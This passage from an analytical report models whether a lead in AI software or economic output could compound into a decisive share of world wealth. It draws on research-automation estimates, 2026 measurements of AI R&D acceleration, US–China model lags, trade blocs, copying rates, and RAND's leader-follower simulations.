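| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 49 | 4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 29 | 2.5 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 17 | 5 weeks |

Software probably can't double 115 times. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient training could become after full automation. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10^28 operations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement, give or take a factor of a hundred. They think efficiency could then improve by another four to ten factors of ten, because people see far less data than their brains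 could learn from, spend little of their time on relevant material and can't share what they know directly.

In total they allow 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 20 to 53 doublings, of training efficiency. Each doubling counts as about two doublings of software in the unit used here, so the ceiling is 40 to 106 doublings, which is below 115 even at the high end.

These limits are largely guesswork. Even the lowest is a millionfold improvement. By comparison, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

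In Davidson and Houlden's model, r also falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling, and this decline matters more than the ceiling. In the median case, r drops below 1 after about 12 doublings, about four months in. Progress is then only 25 percent faster than at the start, and it slows from there. A ten percent lead in software grows to 13 percent and then shrinks again (own calculation). So on the median estimates, feedback between AI and AI research barely widens a small lead.

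In the most favourable case, with p = 0.6 and r starting at 3.6, the fall in r hardly matters, because the leader reaches 99 to 1 long before it nears the ceiling. Even with the lowest ceiling, the leader needs only one more doubling, 18 instead of 17, and takes a day or two longer.

At an 11-day doubling time, a rival with software 10 percent worse is 1.6 days behind. This lag stays constant, so when the leader slows down near the ceiling, the rival gets there about two days later and the ratio of their software levels falls back towards one (own arithmetic).

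Training new models also takes time, and Davidson and Houlden test how this affects their results. They assume that when progress doubles in speed, training runs must take half as long, and that developers give up one doubling of software to achieve this. This assumption barely changes their headline results, but it lowers ε in the most favourable case from 0.43 to 0.30 and raises the time to reach 99 to 1 from five weeks to nearly eight (own arithmetic).

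### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They found a 57 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and an 18 percent chance that they would compress at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, to which computing power and software each contributed about half. Fitting three years of progress into one would therefore take about six years' worth of software improvement.

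Most of that result comes from the initial speed-up rather than feedback. Suppose software speeds up once, by a factor drawn from their range of 2 to 32, and then stays at that pace for a year. Making three years of progress in that year needs a factor of at least 6, which has a 60 percent chance. Making ten years of progress needs a factor of at least 20, which has a 17 percent chance. Both chances are almost the same as in the full model (own arithmetic). A one-time speed-up shortens D but leaves ε at zero, so a small lead stays small.

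Feedback does matter for shorter bursts. The full model gives a 12 percent chance of ten years of progress within four months, which would take a pace 60 times as fast as today's. No initial speed-up in the model's range is that large, so feedback must have strongly accelerated progress in all of these runs. These are the runs in which a small lead in software would grow explosively.

In a version where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden start that version with a median r of 1.7, because easy improvements to software still remain.

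Fast progress can still give a developer a large lead over a rival that started months later. By the 6.6 rule, the lead reaches 99-fold if the leader's software doubles 6.6 times during the lag. If three years of progress happen in one, software doubles 24 times that year, or once every 15 days, so a lag of three and a third months is enough. If ten years of progress happen in one, one month is enough. In the median case, software doubles about every nine days at its fastest, and the lag would have to be two months (own arithmetic).

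### Does scarce computing power lower r?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that a given percentage increase in labour always speeds up research by the same proportion, however few chips each researcher has. In economic terms, they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, and they call this assumption important.

If the elasticity were 0.5, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. With labour and chips equally important at the start, extra labour could at most double effective research effort and make software progress 1.5 times as fast, so the median speed-up of 8 would be impossible. Both p and r would fall to almost zero after full automation, and ε would be negative (own arithmetic).

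Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the best attempt to measure the elasticity, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power at AI companies. They also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their findings as inconclusive. The same paper cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. That shows how much AI companies value experiments, but not how well more thinking could replace them.

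AI researchers seem to expect limited computing power to be a fairly mild bottleneck. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, a scenario of rapid AI development, they said that with a tenth of the computing power they would work about 40 percent more slowly. An elasticity of 0.5 would imply a slowdown of 64 percent, and Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions one of 50 percent (own arithmetic). But the interviewees' answers are guesses about a tenfold cut, and after full automation each automated researcher would have several hundred times less computing power than a human researcher has now.

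Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew as fast as computing power, so its growth never let researchers run more experiments of that size. This second argument is reasonable, but it also means that researchers have always had few such experiments, and that AI researchers would have to share the same few.

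Scarce chips would also change who wins. At an ε of 0.05, the size of a developer's data centres matters far more than how good its software is at the start. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, and on the median assumptions it improves its software 1.5 times as fast. If its software starts equal to a rival's, it is 99 times ahead after about seven months, when its software has doubled 20 times, well within the ceiling (own arithmetic). A ten percent lead in software speeds up the leader's progress by only half a percent, which a rival could more than match with one percent more chips.

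### How fast AI research sped up in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate.

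The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, pointed out in July that AI may write much longer code than people do for the same purpose. Researchers may also use it to write code they would never have bothered with otherwise, or that adds nothing to their research. METR guesses that individual researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive before research as a whole goes twice as fast. That implies a p of about 0.55 (own arithmetic), near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

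The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

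The estimate is quite uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public models alone show much weaker signs of acceleration, and that the case for acceleration depends on data from models Anthropic hasn't released.

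Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour must have become for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra is on METR's staff but didn't work on the assessment. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so if computing power grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments, so she estimates that labour must have become four to nine times as productive at the start of the speed-up. She puts the figure at about ten now, because the easy improvements run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

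If software took three months to double before the speed-up, it now takes a little over a month at Anthropic. Counting in doublings of speed, that is about halfway to the median D of 11 days that Davidson and Houlden expect after full automation (own arithmetic). Their estimate therefore looks reasonable, and may be reached sooner than they assumed. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which AI research at Anthropic is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

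The assessment also bears on the dispute over chips. If labour and chips had an elasticity of 0.5, labour alone could not have made software progress more than 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate implies a larger gain, which would suggest a higher elasticity, but only if Anthropic didn't also give its researchers many more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have had good reason to, because more productive researchers can make good use of more experiments. He calculates that counting the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

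His model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power for research a weight of 0.45. With those weights, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes a 5.3-fold gain in labour if computing power for research grows no faster than before, but only a 2.5-fold gain if it grows in proportion to labour (own arithmetic). Knowing how much computing power Anthropic uses for research would largely settle which of these happened. Until the company or METR publishes that figure, the measured speed-up is consistent with both a mild bottleneck and a severe one.

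The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, on this reading because of the same training method. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability have accelerated, and that reasoning models seem to be the reason. METR's view is partly consistent with this explanation, since it tentatively thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

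Nostalgebraist also notes that progress looks roughly steady both before and after each jump, as expected from a one-time speed-up with a shorter D and an ε near zero. If ε were well above zero, the pace would keep rising within the year after the jump. Dividing the rise in speed by the number of doublings would suggest an ε of about 0.13 for Anthropic's last year (own arithmetic). But that figure also includes the effect of AI gradually doing a larger share of the research, which can speed up progress without any feedback, just as a shift towards heavy industry can speed up an economy without any scale effect.

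Cotra thinks the speed-up may well compound, and her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The best current measurements support a short D but don't yet show whether ε is positive.

### A lead in software is not yet a share of wealth

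A developer whose software is 99 times as good as a rival's can do 99 times as much AI work on each chip. Its total AI labour also depends on how many chips it has, so a rival with 99 times as many chips would match it. Neither number measures ownership of factories, land and power plants.

Better AI software may not lead to better products. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, where results are easy to check, but improve much more slowly at work where they aren't. The feedback in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities, so software progress could accelerate sharply while the leader's revenue hardly changes.

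Progress could also come in a short spurt if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve (own arithmetic). A leader that automated that step first would gain at most one doubling in efficiency, and its rival would gain the same doubling later.

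A software lead becomes wealth mainly through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better models earn more money and the company spends it on chips and data that improve its models further. This loop already operates at individual companies, and unlike the software loop it adds to what the leader owns. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower, because companies have to sell products and buy hardware. In the most favourable case above, the leader holds its 99-fold advantage for about two days, while a new robot factory takes at least six months to build.

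## How large the first lead is: months ahead, shares of output and rival blocs

The formula for time to dominance starts from a lead ratio, but people rarely report leads that way. They say, for example, that Chinese AI models are seven months behind American ones, or that the United States produces a quarter of world output. Converting months into a ratio requires the growth rate, and converting a share requires knowing which rivals will act together.

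### From months to a ratio

Since the lead ratio equals the leader's growth over the lag τ, a leader that has doubled every D years throughout has a ratio of

R = 2^(τ/D)

If its growth has accelerated with exponent ε to a current rate of g, the ratio is R = (1 + εgτ)^(1/ε), which is the earlier lag formula solved for R.

In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives the example of two countries that both grow at 3 percent a year. If one has 50 percent more output, it is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

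In AI, the equivalent of output is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, it doubled about every three months, so a six-month lead meant a fourfold gap. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast, as METR estimates, a six-month lead at that pace means a sixteenfold gap.

Davidson also estimates that in a software explosion as fast as the one in the AI 2027 scenario, a six-month lead would amount to about a millionfold advantage in effective compute. He compares this, very roughly, to having 1,000 times as many researchers who think four times as fast and are also much smarter. A millionfold gain in six months takes 20 doublings, or one every nine days. Davidson and Houlden's median case is about half as fast at its peak (own arithmetic, here and in the table).

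| Lag | Recent pace (doubling every 3 months) | Twice the recent pace | Median software explosion (18 days) | AI 2027 pace (9 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 6 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 1,100 | 1 million |
| 8 months | 6 | 40 | 12,000 | 100 million |

The very large ratios last only until software nears its limits and the rival catches up.

### Does a six-month lag stay six months long?

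The table assumes that today's lag will be just as long when progress is much faster. Kokotajlo (2019) makes the same assumption in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He claims that, several times since the industrial revolution, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and technology projects often have leads that long.

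He imagines a project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months through leaks and sales, and writes that this would be like a 15 to 150 year lead in the industrial era. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal thirty years of industrial-era progress.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) describes a more serious mistake that Kokotajlo later found, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's stock of extra ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same, as with the isolated owners. Two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart likewise get farther apart but stay three seconds apart. But if the leader makes only 10 percent of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, its lead in ideas grows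 only slightly and its lead in time shrinks a lot.

A leader with 300 ideas that its rival lacks is three years ahead if the rival gains 100 a year. If public research speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead (own arithmetic). Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the 20th century. He still thinks a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably be far enough ahead.

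So the right-hand columns of the table apply only to a leader that produces most of its own progress. For any other leader, the lag has to be a forecast of how far behind the rival will be once progress is fast, and today's measurements can't provide one.

### Lags measured in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, the difference between which determines the chance of success. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public.

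CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at cyberattack tasks. GLM-5.2 is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, it found that the open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on long simulated attacks.

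On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But at the frontier's recent pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months. Small choices of method can therefore change the estimated lag by more than half.

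American developers have at times trailed each other by as much. Relative to a straight-line trend in the same index since 2024, OpenAI has ranged from slightly ahead to nearly six months behind, Google DeepMind from slightly ahead to seven months behind, and xAI from one month to almost a year behind.

In July 2026, some people concluded that the American lead in AI had nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks on which Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models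 on cyberattacks. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached 28.5.

Only the lag in months can be converted into a lead ratio, and a lag of four to eight months means a ratio of about 2.5 to 6 at the recent pace. Test scores can't be converted this way. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index, but this doesn't mean a lead ratio of 1.027. Similarly, the American model GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task on CAISI's scale, but this doesn't mean a lead ratio of 14. It means that GPT-5.5 would solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving (own arithmetic).

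This ratio includes gains from both software and chips. If the leader also trained its model with three times as much computing power, a sixfold lead in effective compute would reflect only a twofold lead in software.

The measured lag also understates how far behind a rival would be on its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models or by smuggling in chips. The formula for isolated owners uses the lag without the derived capabilities, which nobody has measured.

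### One country against a united world

The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, more than any other country. If the others trade with each other and share what they learn, though, they form a bloc with a lead ratio of 3 to 1 over it. At ε = 0.55, with the bloc starting at 3 percent growth, the American share would fall to 1 percent in about 56 years (own arithmetic). Davidson's condition is therefore that a country facing a united world must start with more than half of total output.

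Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might well get there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. He applies the same eightfold gain to the ratio between a country and everyone else:

- The United States goes from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73 percent.
- China, at about 20 percent, goes from 1:4 to 8:4, or 67 percent.

The United States needs only a threefold gain to reach half of world output, and China needs a fourfold one. But Britain is a single case, its rise took four centuries, and it never came near half.

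A bloc could start closer to the threshold. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5 percent, a lead ratio of 1.02. At ε = 0.55, the bloc would have to double its output about 18 times to reach a 99 percent share, while the United States, starting at 73 percent, would need about seven doublings (own arithmetic).

Cutting off trade would also reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson considers a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. Shares stay the same, but each side then grows more slowly because it is smaller. At ε = 0.55, the time to dominance becomes 83 percent longer (own arithmetic). He thinks a leader might accept the lower output and slower growth, separate gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that preserve its advantage.

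### When rivals fail to unite

If the rest of the world splits into blocs, the leader only has to be larger than the largest of them. If the United States has 25 percent of world output, China has 20 percent and everyone else is in smaller isolated groups, the lead ratio is 1.25. At ε = 0.55, US output would be 99 times China's after doubling about 12 times (own arithmetic).

Davidson thinks the most likely split has the United States and its allies on one side and the authoritarian countries on the other, and he sees export controls on AI chips as its beginning. Kokotajlo argues that sharing AI research is harder than forming a trade bloc, because research depends much more on a few exceptional people talking face to face.

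People might refuse to join a winning bloc for fear that it would later split and leave them behind. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom unite and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. After seven rounds, only two people would be left (own arithmetic). Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away.

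### Gains from trade

Another argument is that no party can grow faster than the rest of the world for long. Trade makes growth much easier, so a party that refuses to trade falls behind. If it trades and splits the gains evenly with the rest of the world, both gain the same absolute amount, so the party can grow much faster only while it is small. South Korea and the other "Asian Tigers" slowed down once their incomes approached those of rich countries, and Tesla's revenue could grow by 50 percent a year for a decade because it started with a tiny share of car sales.

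If all growth came from trade and each side got half of the gains, a party with 1 percent of the world economy would grow 99 times as fast as the rest, one with 25 percent would grow three times as fast, and one with half would grow at the same rate. A smaller party's share would therefore approach 50 percent. More generally, a party that captures a fraction q of the gains ends up with a share of q, so a 99 percent share requires 99 percent of the gains (own arithmetic).

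This fits Britain's rise, which began at 1 percent. The weak point is the assumption that gains are split evenly. Davidson considers it natural to divide them in proportion to size, which keeps shares constant. A company that was the only seller of the best AI, on the other hand, could demand much more than half. Growth that a principal gets from its own robots and factories doesn't depend on sharing gains.

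### One company against the world's capital

A single company starts with far less than a country, but it is better coordinated and can more easily refuse deals that help its rivals. Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to own more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival's AI caught up.

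The company can't buy the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, so it has to grow its own. The table below varies the two assumptions behind Davidson's monthly doublings, $1 trillion of starting capital and nine months before a rival catches up (my arithmetic).

| Starting capital | Rival catches up in 6 months | In 9 months | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 17 days | 26 days | 69 days |
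| $1 trillion | 21 days | 32 days | 85 days |
| $10 trillion | 34 days | 51 days | 137 days |

Even with $10 trillion and a two-year lead, capital would have to double every four and a half months. With the one-year doubling time that Davidson expects just after human-level AI, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months.

The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A company in a hurry would need the cooperation of suppliers such as ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead, so it could demand a large part of the gains.

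Davidson later starts the nine-month clock after the software explosion, because a rival's AI catches up for good only when software stops improving quickly. This improves the company's chances, since by then it has much better AI and has had longer to experiment with robots. The timing of that catch-up matters because a rival that catches up in AI and owns more capital builds more machines in the next round, learns more from building them and pulls ahead.

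He would still bet against the company. He thinks the most plausible scenarios involve a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double in about a month, with the doublings getting faster. At a constant one-month doubling time, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4 percent of what it needs. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would need an ε of about 0.17 (own arithmetic). With λ = 1 and β = 3, an economy that doubles every month has an ε that high only if new factories take about a week to come into use.

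## How copying and shared ideas slow a growing lead or stop it

In the formula so far, a rival can catch up only by growing. Real rivals also copy the leader by dismantling its products, hiring its staff, reading its papers and training their own AI on the output of its models. Copying lowers the lead ratio towards one while the scale effect raises it, so the formula needs a term for copying.

### How fast growth must be before a lead can widen

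The *catch-up rate*, c, is the yearly rate at which copying shrinks the logarithm of the lead ratio. At c = 0.14, the logarithm halves every five years, so a 21 percent lead shrinks to 10 percent in that time if nothing else changes.

Without copying, the leader grows at g and the rival at g × R^(−ε). The logarithm of the lead ratio therefore rises at g × (1 − R^(−ε)), which is close to ε × g × ln R when the lead is small. Subtracting the effect of copying gives

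d(ln R)/dt = (εg − c) × ln R

A small lead grows if g is above c/ε and shrinks if g is below it. This means the leader's doubling time must be less than ε times the half-life of the gap. The table gives the longest doubling time at which a small lead still grows. The calculations throughout this discussion of the threshold are this report's own.

| Half-life of a gap | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.55 |
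|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (c = 0.14) | 3 months | 1 year | 15 months | 33 months |
| 2.3 years (c = 0.30) | 6 weeks | 5.5 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 6.5 months (c = 1.3) | 10 days | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 3.6 months |

The five-year half-life is an example from Sytsma's RAND report on decisive economic advantage. The 2.3-year half-life is the fastest that a technology gap closes by itself in that report's simulations. It corresponds to a rate of about 30 percent a year, twice the 15 percent at which economists usually assume research knowledge goes out of date. The shortest half-life comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two competing AI programmes.

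World output takes about 23 years to double, so today's growth is far too slow for any entry in the table. At 3 percent growth and ε = 0.55, copying with a half-life of 42 years would be enough to keep a small lead from growing. A fully automated economy that doubles in a year, with the ε of 0.2 from the research model, is exactly at the threshold if copying halves gaps every five years, so a ten percent lead would at first stay at ten percent.

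It wouldn't stay there for long, because hyperbolic growth eventually outruns any constant c. Until then, copying shrinks the lag, which is constant between isolated owners, at roughly the rate c. The leader still has to double 6.6 times within the lag to reach a 99 percent share. Copying hardly changes the date of dominance, since the leader's own time left sets it. But it raises the amount of growth required, as the next table shows for a ten percent lead, a starting doubling time of one year and a five-year half-life.

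| Scale exponent ε | Doublings needed without copying | Doublings needed with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 31 |
| 0.55 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

At ε = 0.25, a leader without copiers would reach a 99 percent share in slightly fewer than the 30 or so doublings that the sun's energy would allow, but copying raises the number needed to slightly more than that. At ε = 0.55 or above, copying barely matters, provided the economy already doubles every year.

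If growth started at today's 3 percent and ε were 0.55, a ten percent lead would shrink for 53 years, to about 0.05 percent, before it began to widen. The leader would need 36 doublings in total instead of 14. When the gap was smallest, a rival could take the lead by becoming 0.03 percent more efficient, so today's ranking would be almost useless for predicting who wins.

### Private and shared exponents

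The catch-up term treats copying as something that closes an existing gap. Shared ideas can also speed up both owners equally, which leaves the gap as it is. To separate the two effects, the scale exponent can be split into a private part, ε_p, which depends on the owner's own size, and a shared part, ε_s, which depends on the combined size of everyone:

growth rate of an owner = k × (own wealth)^(ε_p) × (total wealth)^(ε_s)

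Both owners' growth rates depend on the same total wealth, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The sum of the two exponents sets how fast the world economy speeds up, but the lead ratio depends only on the private exponent, ε_p. If ε_p is zero, as when two owners share all their ideas, their shares of wealth never change.

Suppose the exponents add up to Roodman's 0.55. If all of it is private, a leader that starts ten percent ahead reaches a 99 percent share after doubling 14 times. If 0.25 is private, the leader must double 26 times, and if only 0.05 is private, 115 times. If growth had no ceiling, the leader would reach that share after about 2.6 times the initial doubling time in all three cases, because the shared part speeds up everyone's growth (own arithmetic).

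The historical record can't show how the exponent divides into private and shared parts, because Roodman fitted it to the world total. A rough guide is the share of its progress that an owner produces itself. In the example from *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the leading project makes 10 percent of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research. If a tenth of the exponent is therefore private and the total is 0.2, the project needs about 280 doublings. If it makes 30 percent, it needs about 97 (own arithmetic), which is still more than any physical economy could complete.

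Some advantages of size are private by nature, such as the better deals open to very rich investors, which a poorer rival cannot get just by knowing about them. For a country or a company, though, most of the estimated exponent comes from ideas, so how much of the exponent is private depends on how well those ideas are kept secret.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's model for RAND treats copying as one of several forces acting on the gap between two blocs. It tracks the gaps in technology quality (x), in how widely the economy uses AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income per person (y). Each is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means parity and 4.6 means a hundredfold gap.

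With the letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier ones, the equations are

rate of change of x = a_x × x + b × min(z, h)

rate of change of z = a_z × z + d × x − u × max(z − h, 0)

rate of change of h = a_h × h + v × y

The coefficients a_x, a_z and a_h set how the size of each gap affects its own growth. A negative value closes the gap through copying, imitation or saturation, as c does. The coefficient b represents learning from use, since a bloc that deploys more AI collects more data and improves its models. Better technology leads to wider use at a rate set by d. The coefficient u sets how much deployment slows when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, and v sets how much higher income adds to hardware.

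When investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z if hardware is plentiful and x + h if it is scarce. When investment responds slowly, the capital gap follows the income gap at the rate capital wears out, 7 to 12 percent a year. This delays the income gap but, if hardware is plentiful, can't change whether the technology gap grows.

For each of the first three gaps, the leader also gets a head start. It gains up to 1 a year more than the equations produce for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and then this bonus fades.

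| Coefficient | Range per year | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| a_x, technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge (low end) and forecasts of automated AI research (high end) |
| a_z, deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| a_h, hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| b, learning from use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
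| d, wider use from better technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| u, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| v, hardware bought with extra income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's spending up to wartime mobilisation |

In this model, a lead can outrun copying if a_x is positive, because better AI then speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to keep growing on its own. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. If a_x is negative, deployment and learning can still reinforce each other, and this flywheel widens the gap when b × d is larger than a_x × a_z. With five-year half-lives for both technology and deployment, it is enough for b and d to each exceed 0.14 (own arithmetic).

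The remaining way for a lead to grow is through hardware. The leader spends its extra income on data centres, which let it deploy more AI and learn more, and this raises its income again. The lead grows this way if b × v > a_x × (a_h + v). If technology and hardware gaps both have five-year half-lives and v is 0.05, b has to exceed about 0.25 (own arithmetic). Scarce hardware can therefore protect a leader, though it also slows the leader down.

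### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from these ranges and counted how many runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. At the highest value of v, a leader that far ahead in income spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten.

| Length of head start | Reach a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Reach a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
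|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In every case, 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged back to parity. The rest were on a diverging path but hadn't reached a hundredfold gap, and their leaders' incomes were on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive a_x. Hardware accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment flywheel for only two, because hardware soon limits a leader whose deployment grows quickly. The runs with a positive a_x took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In a summary of the report, Sytsma puts the fastest at about three years and the median for runs without an intelligence explosion at about 14.5 years.

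These shares depend a great deal on the range chosen for a_x. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so about 62 percent of the draws are positive. Around 78 percent of the runs with a positive a_x reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest (own arithmetic). The statement that around half of the runs end in dominance therefore mostly reflects how much of the range lies above zero, and it isn't evidence about how likely a self-feeding lead is.

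The head starts are also large. If the leader gains 0.5 a year in both technology and deployment for two years, the middle of the range, its income is about seven times the follower's before any feedback (own arithmetic). The longer head starts therefore explain part of the rise from 46 to 62 percent, apart from any effect of scale.

Sytsma then tested two packages of measures the follower could take once the leader's income reached five times its own. Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and restrictions on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each package kept the gap below a hundredfold in runs that would otherwise have reached that level.

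| Response at a fivefold gap | Runs with an intelligence explosion | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When denial failed to prevent an intelligence explosion, it delayed the hundredfold gap by about a year at most. Starting denial earlier helped more than making it stronger. Strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of the explosions.

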